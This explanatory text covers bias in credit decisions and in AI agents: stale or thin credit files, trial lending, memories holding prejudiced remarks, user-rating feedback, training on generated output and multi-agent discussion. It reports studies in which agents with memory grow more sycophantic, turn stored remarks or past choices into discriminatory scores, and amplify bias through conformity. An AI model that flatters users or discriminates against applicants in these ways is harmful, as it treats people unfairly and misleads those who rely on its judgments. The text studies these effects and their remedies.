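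An agent can treat two groups differently even when their circumstances have changed equally, if their records are updated at different speeds. Suppose that a year ago 200 of the 1,000 people in each group had an unpaid debt, and half of them have since paid. Group A mostly borrows from banks that update the credit file every month. Group B mostly borrows from firms that update it once a year, and this year's update is due tomorrow. The agent refuses anyone whose file contains an unpaid debt.

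| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Owed a debt a year ago | 200 | 200 |
| Have since paid it | 100 | 100 |
| Owe a debt today | 100 | 100 |
| Have an unpaid debt on file today | 100 | 200 |
| Approved | 900 | 800 |

The approval rates are 90% and 80%, although the groups are in identical financial positions. The gap is entirely due to 100 people in group B who have paid their debts. If they paid at a steady rate, a three-month delay would have affected 25 of them, and the gap would be 2.5 points.

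Delayed updates also hide missed payments. Suppose that another 100 people in each group fell behind on a debt during the year. Group A's files now show 200 unpaid debts. Group B's also show 200, because they still include the debts that have been paid and don't yet include the new ones. Both groups have an approval rate of 80% and the adverse impact ratio is 1, so an audit of approval rates would find nothing wrong. But in group B the agent refuses 100 people who have paid and approves 100 who owe money.

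### Files that hold too little

A credit file can be current and accurate and still contain very little. A lender has less information about someone who has had one credit card for two years than about someone with two decades of cards, car loans and a mortgage. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, asked how much this matters for minority and low-income Americans who apply for mortgages.

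They obtained anonymised credit reports for 50 million people from TransUnion, a large American credit bureau, and linked them to marketing and property data. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and low income from a credit-bureau estimate. Then they tested how well a commercial score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default over the next two years.

People who are refused a mortgage cannot default on it, so mortgage records can't show whether they would have repaid. This is known as the selective labels problem. Blattner and Nelson instead looked at whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. More than 90% of applicants had some other loan or card. Among people who got mortgages, trouble with other debts was closely related to trouble with the mortgage, which gives some support to using other debts as a substitute measure.

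The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for people in the bottom quarter of incomes. This is a difference in noise (random error), which can exist even if the score is correct on average for each group.

Noise hurts good applicants because a sensible lender trusts a noisy score less and gives more weight to the average for similar people. Suppose a woman scores 10 points above her group's average, and the cut-off is 6 points above it. If the lender gives her score a weight of 0.8, it estimates that she is 8 points above average and approves her. If her file is thin and the lender gives the score a weight of only 0.5, it estimates that she is 5 points above average and refuses her. In a group whose average is above the cut-off, the same adjustment helps weak applicants by moving their estimates up towards the average.

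Blattner and Nelson next asked whether better modelling would narrow the gap in accuracy. An existing score might fit the majority well and minorities badly, either because the law keeps race out of the model or because minorities make up a small part of the training data. They built their own models, some simple and some using modern machine learning with 219 facts from each credit report. Fitting a separate model to each group made almost no difference to the gap, and neither did giving the groups equal weight in training.

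Differences in the length, variety and default history of credit files accounted for 46% to 53% of the gap in score accuracy between minority and other applicants. The score's AUC, a measure of its accuracy, was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were roughly twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, and scores were less accurate for people with such defaults.

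The cause of the rest of the gap is less certain. This part was concentrated among people with no past default, whose first default was harder to predict in the disadvantaged groups. Adding data on payday loans did not reduce the gap. Blattner and Nelson suggest that less stable incomes may play a part. If so, no credit file could remove all of the uncertainty about who will default.

An algorithm is limited by the information in an applicant's file. If two applicants have identical thin files but only one will repay, any model that uses only those files must give both the same estimate. An agent could ask for bank statements or rent receipts and might then tell the applicants apart, but only because it had more information. If it used the same file, a fluent explanation of its reasoning would not make its guess any better.

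A model can still do better than existing scores if those scores leave useful information unused, and Albanesi and Vamossy argue that they leave a good deal unused. They tested their model on the same kind of credit-bureau data, from a national sample of a million households. In neighbourhoods with a Black and Hispanic majority, the AUC rose from 0.802 with the conventional score to 0.881 with their model. In other neighbourhoods it rose from 0.864 to 0.910, so the gap between the two groups of neighbourhoods shrank from about 0.06 to 0.03.

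Albanesi and Vamossy present this as evidence against Blattner and Nelson, but the two findings are easier to reconcile than that suggests. Blattner and Nelson's models performed about as well as the commercial score, so there was less improvement for any group to benefit from. They also followed mortgage applicants, while Albanesi and Vamossy followed borrowers in general. When Albanesi and Vamossy looked only at people who appeared in mortgage data, their model ranked minority borrowers about one percentile lower than the conventional score did. They too attribute the remaining gap in accuracy to differences in what the files contain. A better algorithm can probably recover part of what current scores miss, but about half of the gap in their data remained.

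Blattner and Nelson built a model of mortgage lending and made minority applicants' scores as precise as everyone else's, leaving their actual risk of default unchanged. The approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half of the gap with other applicants. For low-income applicants the gap narrowed by only 0.8 points, partly because with more precise scores lenders also rejected people they had been approving by mistake. The model simplifies the market by assuming that lenders compete perfectly and do not vary the interest rate, but the results suggest that thin files prevent minority applicants from getting a substantial number of loans.

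Thin files also tend to stay thin, because someone who cannot get a loan cannot build a record of repaying one. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", after the economists' term for an effect that outlasts its cause.

### Paying to find out

A lender can learn more about the applicants it refused without making any risky loans. It can check how they handled their other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did, although this helps least with people who have no other debts. It can also guess whether they would have repaid and train its model on the guesses, which credit specialists call reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues compared several such methods on small loans from Monedo, a lender operating in Spain. When the model learned only from approved applicants, 23.9% of the loans it would have approved went bad. The best method lowered this to 22.1%. Treating every refused applicant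 as a defaulter raised it to 31.4%.

The direct remedy is for the lender to approve some of the people it would otherwise refuse. "If you're a bank, you could give loans to people and see who pays," Blattner told Andrews (2021), in *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit Scores*. Computer scientists call this exploration. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that the lender need not decide every case at random, as long as each kind of applicant has some chance of approval. It can keep approving everyone it expects to repay and add a small random share of the others. It then weights each result by one divided by the chance of approval, as the police can do with discovered offences.

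The lender has to set those chances deliberately. An agent built on a language model may give different answers from one run to the next, so it might occasionally approve an applicant it would usually refuse. But the lender cannot weight the result correctly without knowing how likely that approval was.

The cost of trial loans depends on how wrong the old estimate was. Suppose again that a repaid loan earns £100 and a default costs £400, and that the agent estimates that 75% of applicants with temporary jobs will repay. If that estimate is right, 100 trial loans lose £2,500. If the true rate is 85%, they earn £2,500, as will each later 100 loans. Even then, the repayment rate measured from 100 loans has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, too wide to be sure that the true rate is above the 80% cut-off. With 400 loans the margin falls to about 3.5 points, but the loss if the 75%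 estimate is right rises to £10,000.

Real trials can be expensive. When Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, 66% of those loans went bad, compared with 39% of its ordinary ones. That is about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have produced. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes another online lender that approved every application for three weeks. It had previously approved about 37% of first applications.

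*Adaptive Bounded Exploration* proposes limiting the cost by setting a floor below which the lender never experiments and restricting how often it experiments above the floor. But the lender still learns nothing about anyone below the floor. The paper also considers decisions that fall between full approval and refusal, which give noisier evidence. A small first loan might be one such decision.

The lender pays for the defaults at first, though it may recover the money by charging other customers more. It may not get the full benefit of what it learns, because lenders report repayments to credit bureaus, so a rival can see that a trial customer has paid and offer her a better deal. A single lender may therefore run fewer trials than would be good for borrowers as a whole.

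Trial borrowers also take a risk. If they repay, they benefit from the loan and a better credit file, but if they default, they may owe money they cannot pay, and Andrews notes that one or two blemishes do disproportionate damage to a thin file. To protect borrowers, a lender could keep trial loans small or agree not to report defaults on them.

Outside lending, gathering data through random decisions can harm people who never applied for anything. Sending patrols at random to districts with few records would improve the data, but it would also expose residents there to more stops. Making bail decisions at random would mean releasing some defendants whom a court thinks dangerous, and they could harm someone.

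## Memory, user feedback and training on an agent's own output

An AI agent with a memory adds to its records in every conversation, usually without anyone deciding what goes in, whereas a lender that makes trial loans adds to its records on purpose.

### How a remark becomes a reason

A loan officer might complain to an agent that people from Eastfield, one part of town, never answer letters. If the memory system shortens the saved exchange to "Eastfield residents do not answer letters", the record leaves out who said it and in what mood, so an opinion looks like a fact.

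Three weeks later, a woman from Eastfield applies for a loan. The memory system converts her application into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with the lists for stored entries, and returns the closest matches, including the line about Eastfield. The software adds that line to the model's input next to the credit report and the lending rules, and the input may not show that the line began as a grumble. The model might infer that this applicant would be hard to reach if she missed a payment, and raise her interest rate. If the agent saves that decision too, the next applicant from Eastfield will match two entries instead of one.

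This can happen even when the model itself is unbiased, if it tends to agree with what it has stored about its users. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems for sycophancy, which means putting agreement with users ahead of accuracy. On science questions, strict sycophancy was two to four times as common with these systems as with a plain record of the chat.

### An experiment with planted remarks

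Ma and colleagues tested this whole process on six language models, each combined with three memory systems (Mem0, LangMem and Letta). An agent answered exam questions over 100 turns, and another model worked prejudiced remarks into 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the questions. For example, the user might mention an older colleague who was baffled by a new tool that a younger one mastered at once. Every exchange went into the agent's memory.

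Every 20 turns, the researchers paused the conversation and tested the agent on a benchmark of 3,776 decision scenarios in nine domains: race, gender, income, age, nationality, religion, sexual orientation, disability and appearance. The agent scored each person from 0 to 100 on a measure such as expected salary or creditworthiness. Versions of a scenario differed only in the person's group. The agent could consult its memory during these tests but not add to it.

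The measure of bias is the population standard deviation of the groups' average scores. Before any conversation, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave average scores of 49 to people with low incomes, 54 to those with middle incomes and 90 to those with high incomes, a standard deviation of about 18 points. Its averages for women, men and non-binary people were 44, 50 and 48, a standard deviation of about 2. When there are only two groups, the standard deviation is half the gap between their averages.

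The measure does not reflect which group scores higher. DeepSeek scored people with impaired mobility above people with no disability (95 against 86), and this adds to the spread just as the opposite result would.

Bias tended to grow as the prejudiced remarks accumulated, but the amount varied widely between models. It barely grew in GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, even at high injection rates. It grew less in Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, than in the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Next-80B. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because small models are worse at picking up cues from context. If so, they would also be worse at using the memories that an agent is supposed to use.

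The choice of memory system also mattered. With remarks in 30% of the questions, DeepSeek's average spread rose by 5.65 points over 80 turns with Mem0 but by 1.72 with Letta. Claude-Haiku-3 did worst with LangMem. A lender therefore can't predict how its agent will behave by testing the model without its memory system.

The researchers also planted one kind of prejudice at a time and looked for changes in bias in the other domains. Bias rose in 70.19% of these cross-domain pairings. For example, remarks that poor people are unreliable often went with lower scores for racial minorities in hiring. Chance alone would produce a rise in about half of the pairings, so the spillover looks real, though the percentage counts a tiny rise the same as a large one. Remarks about older workers, however, often reduced the other biases. Ma and colleagues think this is because these remarks focus on speed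 and efficiency, which may have drawn the model's attention away from religion or nationality.

### Tagging suspect memories

The simplest remedy tested was a fixed instruction to disregard stereotypes and judge people on merit. With LangMem, this reduced the rise in bias by 4% for DeepSeek and 15% for Claude-Haiku-3. The instruction sometimes made the model overcompensate in favour of disadvantaged groups, which also widens the spread.

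Their other remedy uses a separate "auditor" model, which has no memory of its own. It inspects a memory and, if it detects signs of bias, attaches a tag identifying the bias, with advice for the agent on how to correct for it. The table gives the rise in spread over 80 turns.

| Deciding model and memory system | No remedy | Tags from Llama-3.2-3B | Tags from DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Mem0 | 5.65 | 6.25 | 2.55 |
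| DeepSeek-V3.1, LangMem | 2.31 | 1.85 | 1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Letta | 1.72 | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| Claude-Haiku-3, Mem0 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Claude-Haiku-3, LangMem | 2.43 | 2.55 | 1.10 |
| Claude-Haiku-3, Letta | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Using DeepSeek, the stronger auditor, shrank the rise by 43% to 55% in every row, which still left about half of it. When Llama-3.2-3B was the auditor, the rise grew in three rows and shrank in three, so a weak auditor can't be relied on. Llama had resisted biased memories when making decisions itself, but it was poor at spotting them for another model.

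Ma and colleagues are inconsistent about when the tagging happens. In their abstract and introduction, the auditor tags an exchange before the agent stores it. But in their description of the method, the auditor inspects memories that the agent has already retrieved, and the auditor's instructions include the phrase "retrieved memory fragment". The instructions are the best evidence of what the researchers ran, so the results in the table most likely come from tagging at retrieval.

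Tagging a remark at retrieval leaves the stored copy unchanged, so another agent that reads the same memory without an auditor gets no warning. It also requires a check at every retrieval. Tagging it when it is first stored requires only one check, but the auditor has to judge the remark without knowing which decision it will affect, and any mistake stays in the memory.

### Memories without prejudiced remarks

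The planted remarks show that a memory can carry prejudice from a conversation into an unrelated decision. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose how often to insert the remarks and nobody knows the real rates. The remarks also came from a prepared list of stereotypes, nearly all aimed at disadvantaged groups, whereas a real lender's staff would hold a mixture of views and voice them less regularly. However, the experiment may understate the problem in one respect, because the agent never stored its test decisions, so a biased decision could not influence the next one.

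An agent can also pick up bias from a history that contains no prejudiced remarks. Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025), in *From Personalization to Prejudice*, built a hiring agent whose memory held the past shortlisting choices of 1,000 simulated recruiters. These choices followed the usual gender balance of each profession, so recruiters in mostly female fields tended to have picked women. The agent treated these patterns as preferences, though no recruiter had expressed any, and 60.5% of the search instructions it wrote for itself mentioned a preferred gender.

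In the cleanest test, the agent used its memory to re-rank a list of ten men and ten women. The researchers measured men's share of the list, giving more weight to candidates near the top because recruiters look at them first. That share started at 52% or 53%. Re-ranking raised it to 58% for recruiters who had previously picked men and lowered it to 40% for those who had picked women. When the researchers removed explicit gender markers from the memory and the candidates' biographies, re-ranking barely changed the shares, but words such as "actress" and "husband" still revealed some people's gender.

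*Memories that Discriminate* (2026), also about hiring agents, warns that a model's safeguards may miss a biased reading of memory when the memory contains no stereotyped phrase. Companies also have a reason to keep memory, because in Gharat and colleagues' tests it produced candidates who more closely resembled the ones each recruiter had chosen before.

Stored facts about the user can also bias a model. *The Personalization Trap* (2026) gave models the same emotional scenario with different user profiles in memory, and several strong models interpreted it more accurately when the profile described a socially advantaged person.

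### Ratings that differ between groups

A lender can delete a bad entry from an agent's memory, but it's much harder to undo a change to the model itself. Providers often train new versions of a model on user ratings, so those ratings can cause such changes.

Suppose that 80% of the customers who rate a lender's agent belong to group A, and 70% of them prefer brief answers. The other 20% belong to group B, and 80% of them want a full explanation. Customers choose the brief answer in 60% of all comparisons (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). Training on these ratings makes the agent briefer with everyone, so most people in group B get worse service even though every customer rated honestly.

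In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) measured how much user ratings can change a model. They trained two identical copies of each model on simulated ratings based on opinion surveys. One copy's ratings came from an audience of 90% Democrats and the other's from an audience of 90% Republicans. They then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties disagree. The copies chose different answers to 12% of the questions for Mistral-7B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 41% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Some of these differences may be due to chance in training, and the researchers didn't train pairs on the same audience to measure how much. But for each model, the average difference went in the expected political direction in all five runs, which would happen by chance one time in 32.

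In single runs with a smaller model, raising the number of raters per question from 10 to 50 increased disagreement between the copies from 21% to 33%, although the raters' opinions were no more extreme. Training both copies on ratings from the whole population instead reduced disagreement from 31.9% to 3.8%.

The 90/10 split was a deliberate stress test, and the groups were political parties, not groups that discrimination law protects. Pooling the ratings also solves a different problem from the lender's. It makes two models agree, but their shared answer may still suit the majority. The ratings in the example of brief answers were already pooled.

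The agent could instead learn to answer each group differently. Törnberg and colleagues tried this by telling models during training which party each user supported. Mistral-7B then answered about 19–24% of new questions differently for Democrats and Republicans. A lender that trained an agent to distinguish users this way by race or sex would risk disparate treatment.

Ratings may also reflect the model's influence on the people who give them. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased model adopted its racial preferences almost exactly. If those people rate the model's choices, they will tend to approve of its bias, and the next version will learn from their approval.

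Customers who get poor service may leave, so later data will contain less from them. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. They repeatedly trained a model on its own continuations of news articles, reducing the share of left-leaning articles each round to represent departing users. After three rounds, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's continuations that leaned right had risen from 56% to 71%. When they trained the model on real articles instead, with the same falling share of left-leaning ones, the figure reached only 60%. The departures alone account for about a quarter of the rise, and most of the rest probably comes from training on generated text. The researchers fixed the rate of departure in advance, so the experiment can't predict how many users would really leave.

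### Training on generated data

A lender might train a new agent on text or decisions the old one produced, because such data is cheap and plentiful. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied the effects of repeating this kind of training over many generations of models that classify or generate images. In one set-up, each classifier learned from labels its predecessor had assigned. On two datasets of coloured digits, accuracy fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations, and the gaps between groups grew.

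In another set-up, each image generator was trained on pictures from the previous one. With celebrity faces, the minority gender group eventually disappeared from the output. With a second set of faces, the pictures deteriorated but the balance between groups remained, so it was hard to predict who would lose out. These were worst cases, since all the generated data came from the previous model. When half of the training data was real, the decline was much slower.

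Part of the explanation is the exaggeration described earlier, where a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, turning a 60/40 split between "she" and "he" into 69/31. If the next model learns from this output exactly and uses the same temperature, it squares the odds again, so the share of "she" rises to 84%, and one round later to 96%. Drawing words in their learned proportions would avoid this growth. This fits with earlier research. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) found that amplification depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

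Small groups can also disappear from training data by chance. If 1% of examples concern a group and the next model trains on 100 random examples, there is a 37% chance that none of them concerns that group. A later model that trains only on generated data then has no examples from which to learn about the group.

Evidence from language models is more mixed. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small model on professional biographies it had written. Their gender gap score measured the difference between how well the model identified men's professions and women's. When the model continued the openings of real biographies, the score rose from 13.18 to 19.38 over five rounds. When it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real ones, the score rose to 18.82 in the second round but ended at 13.45.

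The gap may have closed by that point because the model had become bad at the task for everyone. Its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge had by then fallen from 42% to 25%, about what guessing would give on questions with four options.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found much less amplification. They gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and trained each new model on its predecessor's output. When the models trained on generated documents, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs, and in most it stayed level or faded. Amplification was also sensitive to small changes. In one case, a trait grew when the researchers used 24 examples to instill it but faded when they used 26.

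Two differences between the studies may explain their apparent conflict. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified only if it rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, so they would have ignored smaller increases. The traits they studied also came from small sets of examples planted for the experiment. Associations between gender and occupation appear in much of the text that a model learns from, so they may be harder to dilute.

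Roe and colleagues found that one kind of training, which resembles learning from user ratings, reliably amplified a model's traits. They repeatedly trained a model to prefer its latest answers to those of the original model. When each round built on the last, a trait could keep growing until it reached an extreme. Amplification mostly vanished when they restarted from the original model in each round. A lender that updates its agent every month on fresh ratings is closer to the first, riskier method.

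Restarting is therefore a sensible precaution, but it doesn't always work. Proskurina and colleagues also restarted in some of their tests, and the gender gap still ended at about 18 or 19. Keeping old human-written data in the mix is similarly unreliable. Wang and colleagues found that it slowed the growth of bias, but in Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification*, an experiment with the much older GPT-2, it didn't stop a political slant from growing.

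Developers can easily miss growing bias if they check a new model against data that an earlier one produced. When Wyllie and colleagues scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels, it appeared nearly 100% accurate, with no difference in error rates between groups. Proskurina and colleagues' model likewise became better at predicting its own training text while its gender gap grew. A lender that tests its new agent on the old agent's decisions would make the same mistake, so it needs some test cases with outcomes that didn't come from a model.

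## Bias across several steps and several agents

A loan decision often takes several steps, and small disadvantages at each step can add up to a large one. Suppose a lender puts every application through five screens: an identity check, a document check, a credit score, an affordability test and a fraud check. Each screen passes 90% of the group A applicants who reach it and 85.5% of those from group B, so its adverse impact ratio is 0.95, well above the four-fifths mark. Of 1,000 applicants in each group, 590 from group A and 457 from group B pass all five screens, so the ratio for the whole process is 0.77, below the mark. With five equal screens, each would need a ratio of at least 0.957 to keep the overall ratio at 0.80.

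Multiplying the ratios like this is correct if each ratio compares only the people who reached that screen. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) proves the same rule for equality of opportunity. A qualified person's chance of passing two stages is the chance of passing the first multiplied by the chance of passing the second among qualified people who passed the first. The ratio between groups across both stages is therefore the product of the ratios at each stage.

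Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. In an example from Bower and colleagues, a company has 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, interviews 20 people and hires two. If it favours the minority by a factor of three when choosing whom to interview, about five of the 20 interviewees come from the minority. If it then favours the majority by a factor of three when hiring, the minority gets 10% of the jobs on average, which matches its share of the applicants. An auditor who saw only the interview list would conclude that the company favoured the minority.

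### When the ratios do not multiply

A lender may find it easier to test each screen on the full pool of applicants. The ratios from such tests do not necessarily multiply to give the overall ratio. If all five screens reject the same people, perhaps because they all require a document those people lack, the last four remove no one else and the overall ratio stays at 0.95.

The overall ratio can also be far worse than the product of the screens' ratios. Suppose everyone in group B has a 75% chance of passing each of five screens, while half of group A is certain to pass each one and the other half has a 50% chance. On the full pool, every screen passes 75% of each group, so its ratio is 1. But if the screens decide independently, only 24% of group B passes all five, compared with 52% of group A, and the overall ratio is 0.46. Tests on the full pool miss this because the mix of applicants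 changes after each screen. After the first, two-thirds of the remaining group A applicants are certain to pass the rest, up from half in the full pool.

Dwork and Ilvento (2018) used these two groups in *Fairness Under Composition* for the opposite situation, where a person needs only one approval. With these pass rates, someone who applies to two lenders gets at least one approval 94% of the time in group B and 88% in group A. The same pass rates therefore hurt group B when applicants need every approval and group A when they need only one.

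Testing a stage on the right people can still mislead if the test uses only that stage's own standard. Bower and colleagues note that their rule requires every stage to be fair to people who qualify for the final outcome, whereas the staff running a stage may care only about who qualifies for that stage. A document check that passes everyone with complete papers treats both groups alike by its own standard. But if 90% of creditworthy people in group A have complete papers and only 70% in group B do, the check passes creditworthy people in group B at 0.78 times the rate of those in group A, and fair screens at later stages will not correct the gap.

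Steps can also compete for the same person. Suppose a bank's agent shows each customer at most one offer. The loan offer suits half of older customers and half of younger ones. The savings offer, which takes priority, suits 60% of older customers and 20% of younger ones. If, within each age group, suiting one offer is unrelated to suiting the other, the loan offer reaches 20% of older customers (0.4 × 0.5) and 40% of younger ones (0.8 × 0.5). Under Dwork and Ilvento's main definition, a rule is fair if people who are similar for the purpose of a task have similar chances. They proved that for almost any two tasks, there are rules that are fair separately but unfair in competition, however the system chooses for people who qualify under both. They propose picking one of the products at random and then applying only that product's rule. With a fair coin, the loan offer would reach 25% of each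 age group, though the bank would make fewer offers overall.

### Teams that discuss a case

Agents can also read one another's opinions and change their own, in which case their pass rates aren't separate and can't be multiplied. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* tested this with ten language models in teams of three. Twelve teams predicted whether each of 488 people earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight teams predicted whether each of 763 German bank customers was a high credit risk. The agents discussed each case until they agreed, for at most five rounds. In one format they read one another's answers from the start, and in the other each agent wrote a draft before seeing the others' answers.

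The table gives the difference in accuracy between men and women on the income data for three of the teams.

| Team | Members working alone | Open discussion | Drafts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

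The Mistral team had a larger gap than any of its members, while the Gemini Flash team had a smaller one. Across all the teams, the median change in the accuracy gap was a 3% reduction on the income data and an 8% reduction on the credit data, compared with a member working alone. Four of the other five measures also tended to shrink, and only the gap in precision tended to grow. But a few increases were large, and at the 95th percentile the accuracy gap grew by 38% on the income data and 45% on the credit data.

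The researchers also report that, in extreme cases, discussion increased bias by up to a factor of ten. That figure appears to come from dividing by a very small number. Grok 4's precision differed between men and women by only 0.023 when it worked alone. In open discussion, its team had a gap of 0.256, which is about 11 times as large but still smaller than the 0.277 gap that the team's worst member, Claude Sonnet 4, had when working alone.

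The smaller changes in the table could easily be due to chance. The models were right about 80% of the time. If a third of the 488 people were women, the measured accuracy gap between women and men has a standard error of about 0.04, so a measured gap of 0.109 is compatible with a true gap from about 0.03 to 0.18. Comparisons between a team and its members are more precise, because they all judged the same people and tended to get the same cases wrong. Only cases that one got right and the other got wrong can change the gap. If those were 5% to 10% of the total, the standard error of a change in the gap would be about 0.02 to 0.03.

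The Mistral team's gap exceeded its members' gaps by 0.018 to 0.028, roughly one standard error. A difference of 0.024 could arise if the team misjudged the incomes of four women whom a member judged correctly. With 12 teams and two formats, we would expect chance alone to produce a few results outside the range of the members. The difference between Grok 4 (0.158) and its team in open discussion (0.080) is harder to explain by chance, so discussion probably brought that team's gap well below that of its most biased member.

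The result also depends on how bias is measured. Among people who earned more than $50,000, the Mistral team in open discussion correctly identified men and women as high earners almost equally often, with a gap of 0.003, while its members' gaps ranged from 0.069 to 0.151. On this measure, called equality of opportunity, the study's main example of a team more biased than its members looks less biased than all of them. This result is even less certain, because the sample contains few high earners. The study does not establish that discussion created new bias in this team, but it does support the researchers' advice to test the team itself, because a lender could not have predicted from the members' results which of these outcomes to expect.

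### Chains that grow more certain

In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) arranged agents in chains and gave them 70 scenarios adapted from a test by the AI company Anthropic. Each scenario describes three people of different ages, genders and races, and the agents decide who should get priority for something such as a job or a kidney transplant. The first agent gives each person a probability, with the three adding up to 1, and explains its reasons. Each later agent reads the scenario and the earlier reasoning before giving its own probabilities.

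Li and colleagues measured bias with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. By their formula, the coefficient for three options is the largest probability minus the smallest. It is 0 if each option has a probability of one third and 1 if one option has all the probability. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 the formula gives 0.4, and for 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 it gives 0.6. The paper's worked examples give 0.267 and 0.400 instead, because they divide by the number of options (three) rather than by one less (two), as the formula does. The maximum on that version is 0.667. The slip does not affect the main results if the researchers used one version throughout, because they report each agent's average as a multiple of the first agent's.

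That multiple rose along the chains in all eight models tested. In a more densely connected network, it reached 2.04 after four rounds for GPT-4o-mini, 1.20 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.44 for a mixture of the two. Giving the agents different professions, such as doctor and lawyer, did not prevent the rise. Adding an agent told to re-examine the others' reasoning lowered the multiple for some models, but it rose again at the next agent.

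These results show that the agents became more decisive, but not that they became less fair. A system that gave the man a probability of 0.4 and the other two people 0.3 each in all 70 scenarios would favour men every time, yet its Gini coefficient would be only 0.1. A system that chose the winner by fair lottery and gave that person a probability of 1 would favour no group, but it would have the maximum Gini coefficient.

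Some scenarios also contain a relevant reason to prefer one person. In one, the kidney patients are 50, 80 and 90 years old. Successive agents in a chain gave the youngest patient 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, reasoning that he would probably benefit for longest. Whether age should count in allocating organs is ethically disputed, but the measure treats any departure from equal thirds as bias, which assumes that it should not. The instructions also told agents to consider age, race and gender, so an agent that gave them weight was following its instructions. In another scenario, agents decide whether to suspend a user's account for a post bordering on hate speech. They gave "priority" to a 100-year-old woman without making clear whether she should be suspended or spared.

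Li and colleagues came closer to measuring unfairness by counting whom a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents finally chose. The chain favoured younger people, women and Black people. But the analysis covers one model and only the last agent's choices, so it does not show whether the chain strengthened these preferences or merely passed them on from the first agent.

Growing certainty can still harm a loan applicant. The later agents in these chains had no new facts, only arguments based on the same description. An agent that treats those arguments as independent evidence counts the same facts twice. If the first agent's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second combines them with its own identical probabilities, the result is about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities in the same way. In the account-suspension scenario, the favoured person's probability rose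 similarly, from 0.5 to 0.6 and then 0.7. If the first agent in a lender's chain rates an applicant slightly lower because of her neighbourhood, the others may turn that small difference into a firm refusal, and a manager would see that all four agents agreed.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, agents assessing three visa applicants gave balanced answers until the researchers added one sentence, which said that young people are often responsible for innovative achievements. The first agent then strongly favoured the youngest applicant and cited the sentence, and the later agents favoured that applicant even more. The researchers call the sentence neutral, but it generalises about an age group, much like the remarks that can enter an agent's memory. This is a single scenario, so it illustrates how bias can grow from one agent to the next but doesn't show how often that happens.

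### When discussion reduces bias

Whether a discussion amplifies a bias depends partly on how readily the agents follow one another. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, models this with an equation from the physics of magnets. Suppose agents repeatedly choose between two options, and let *m* be their average choice, from −1 if all choose one option to +1 if all choose the other. In simplified form, the average in the next round is

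*m*(next) = tanh(*K* × *m* + *b*).

Here *b* is the agents' own lean, and *K* is how strongly they conform relative to how random their answers are. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between −1 and +1.

With a slight lean (*b* = 0.1), about 55% of agents choose the favoured option if they ignore one another (*K* = 0). After discussion, that share settles at about 60% with mild conformity (*K* = 0.5) and about 95% with strong conformity (*K* = 1.5). The behaviour changes at *K* = 1, above which even a tiny lean can lead nearly the whole group to choose the favoured option. This change is sharp only in very large groups, and is gradual in teams of three to ten agents.

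*K* rises with the number of colleagues each agent can see and falls as the temperature setting increases. In Okawa's experiments, teams of ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents chose share portfolios. At temperatures below 0.5, they settled on portfolios heavy in American shares within a round or two and earned lower returns. Higher temperatures weakened this consensus, and fewer links between agents had the same effect in simpler tasks. Mixing models also helped. Teams of three copies of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek ended with averages between −0.7 and 0.5, while mixed teams stayed between −0.5 and 0.2.

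Models also differed in how much they conformed. In a task where agents assigned jobs to a woman's or a man's name, Okawa estimated that DeepSeek conformed most. The GPT models tended to move away from the majority (negative conformity). The same discussion could therefore amplify a bias in one model and dampen it in another.

Raising the temperature weakens the group's consensus by making each agent's answer more random. This is an awkward remedy for a lender, because the same application might be approved one day and rejected the next. Mixing models avoids that problem but may not help much if the models lean the same way. In Li and colleagues' network, the mixed team became more decisive than DeepSeek-R1 alone, but less decisive than GPT-4o-mini.

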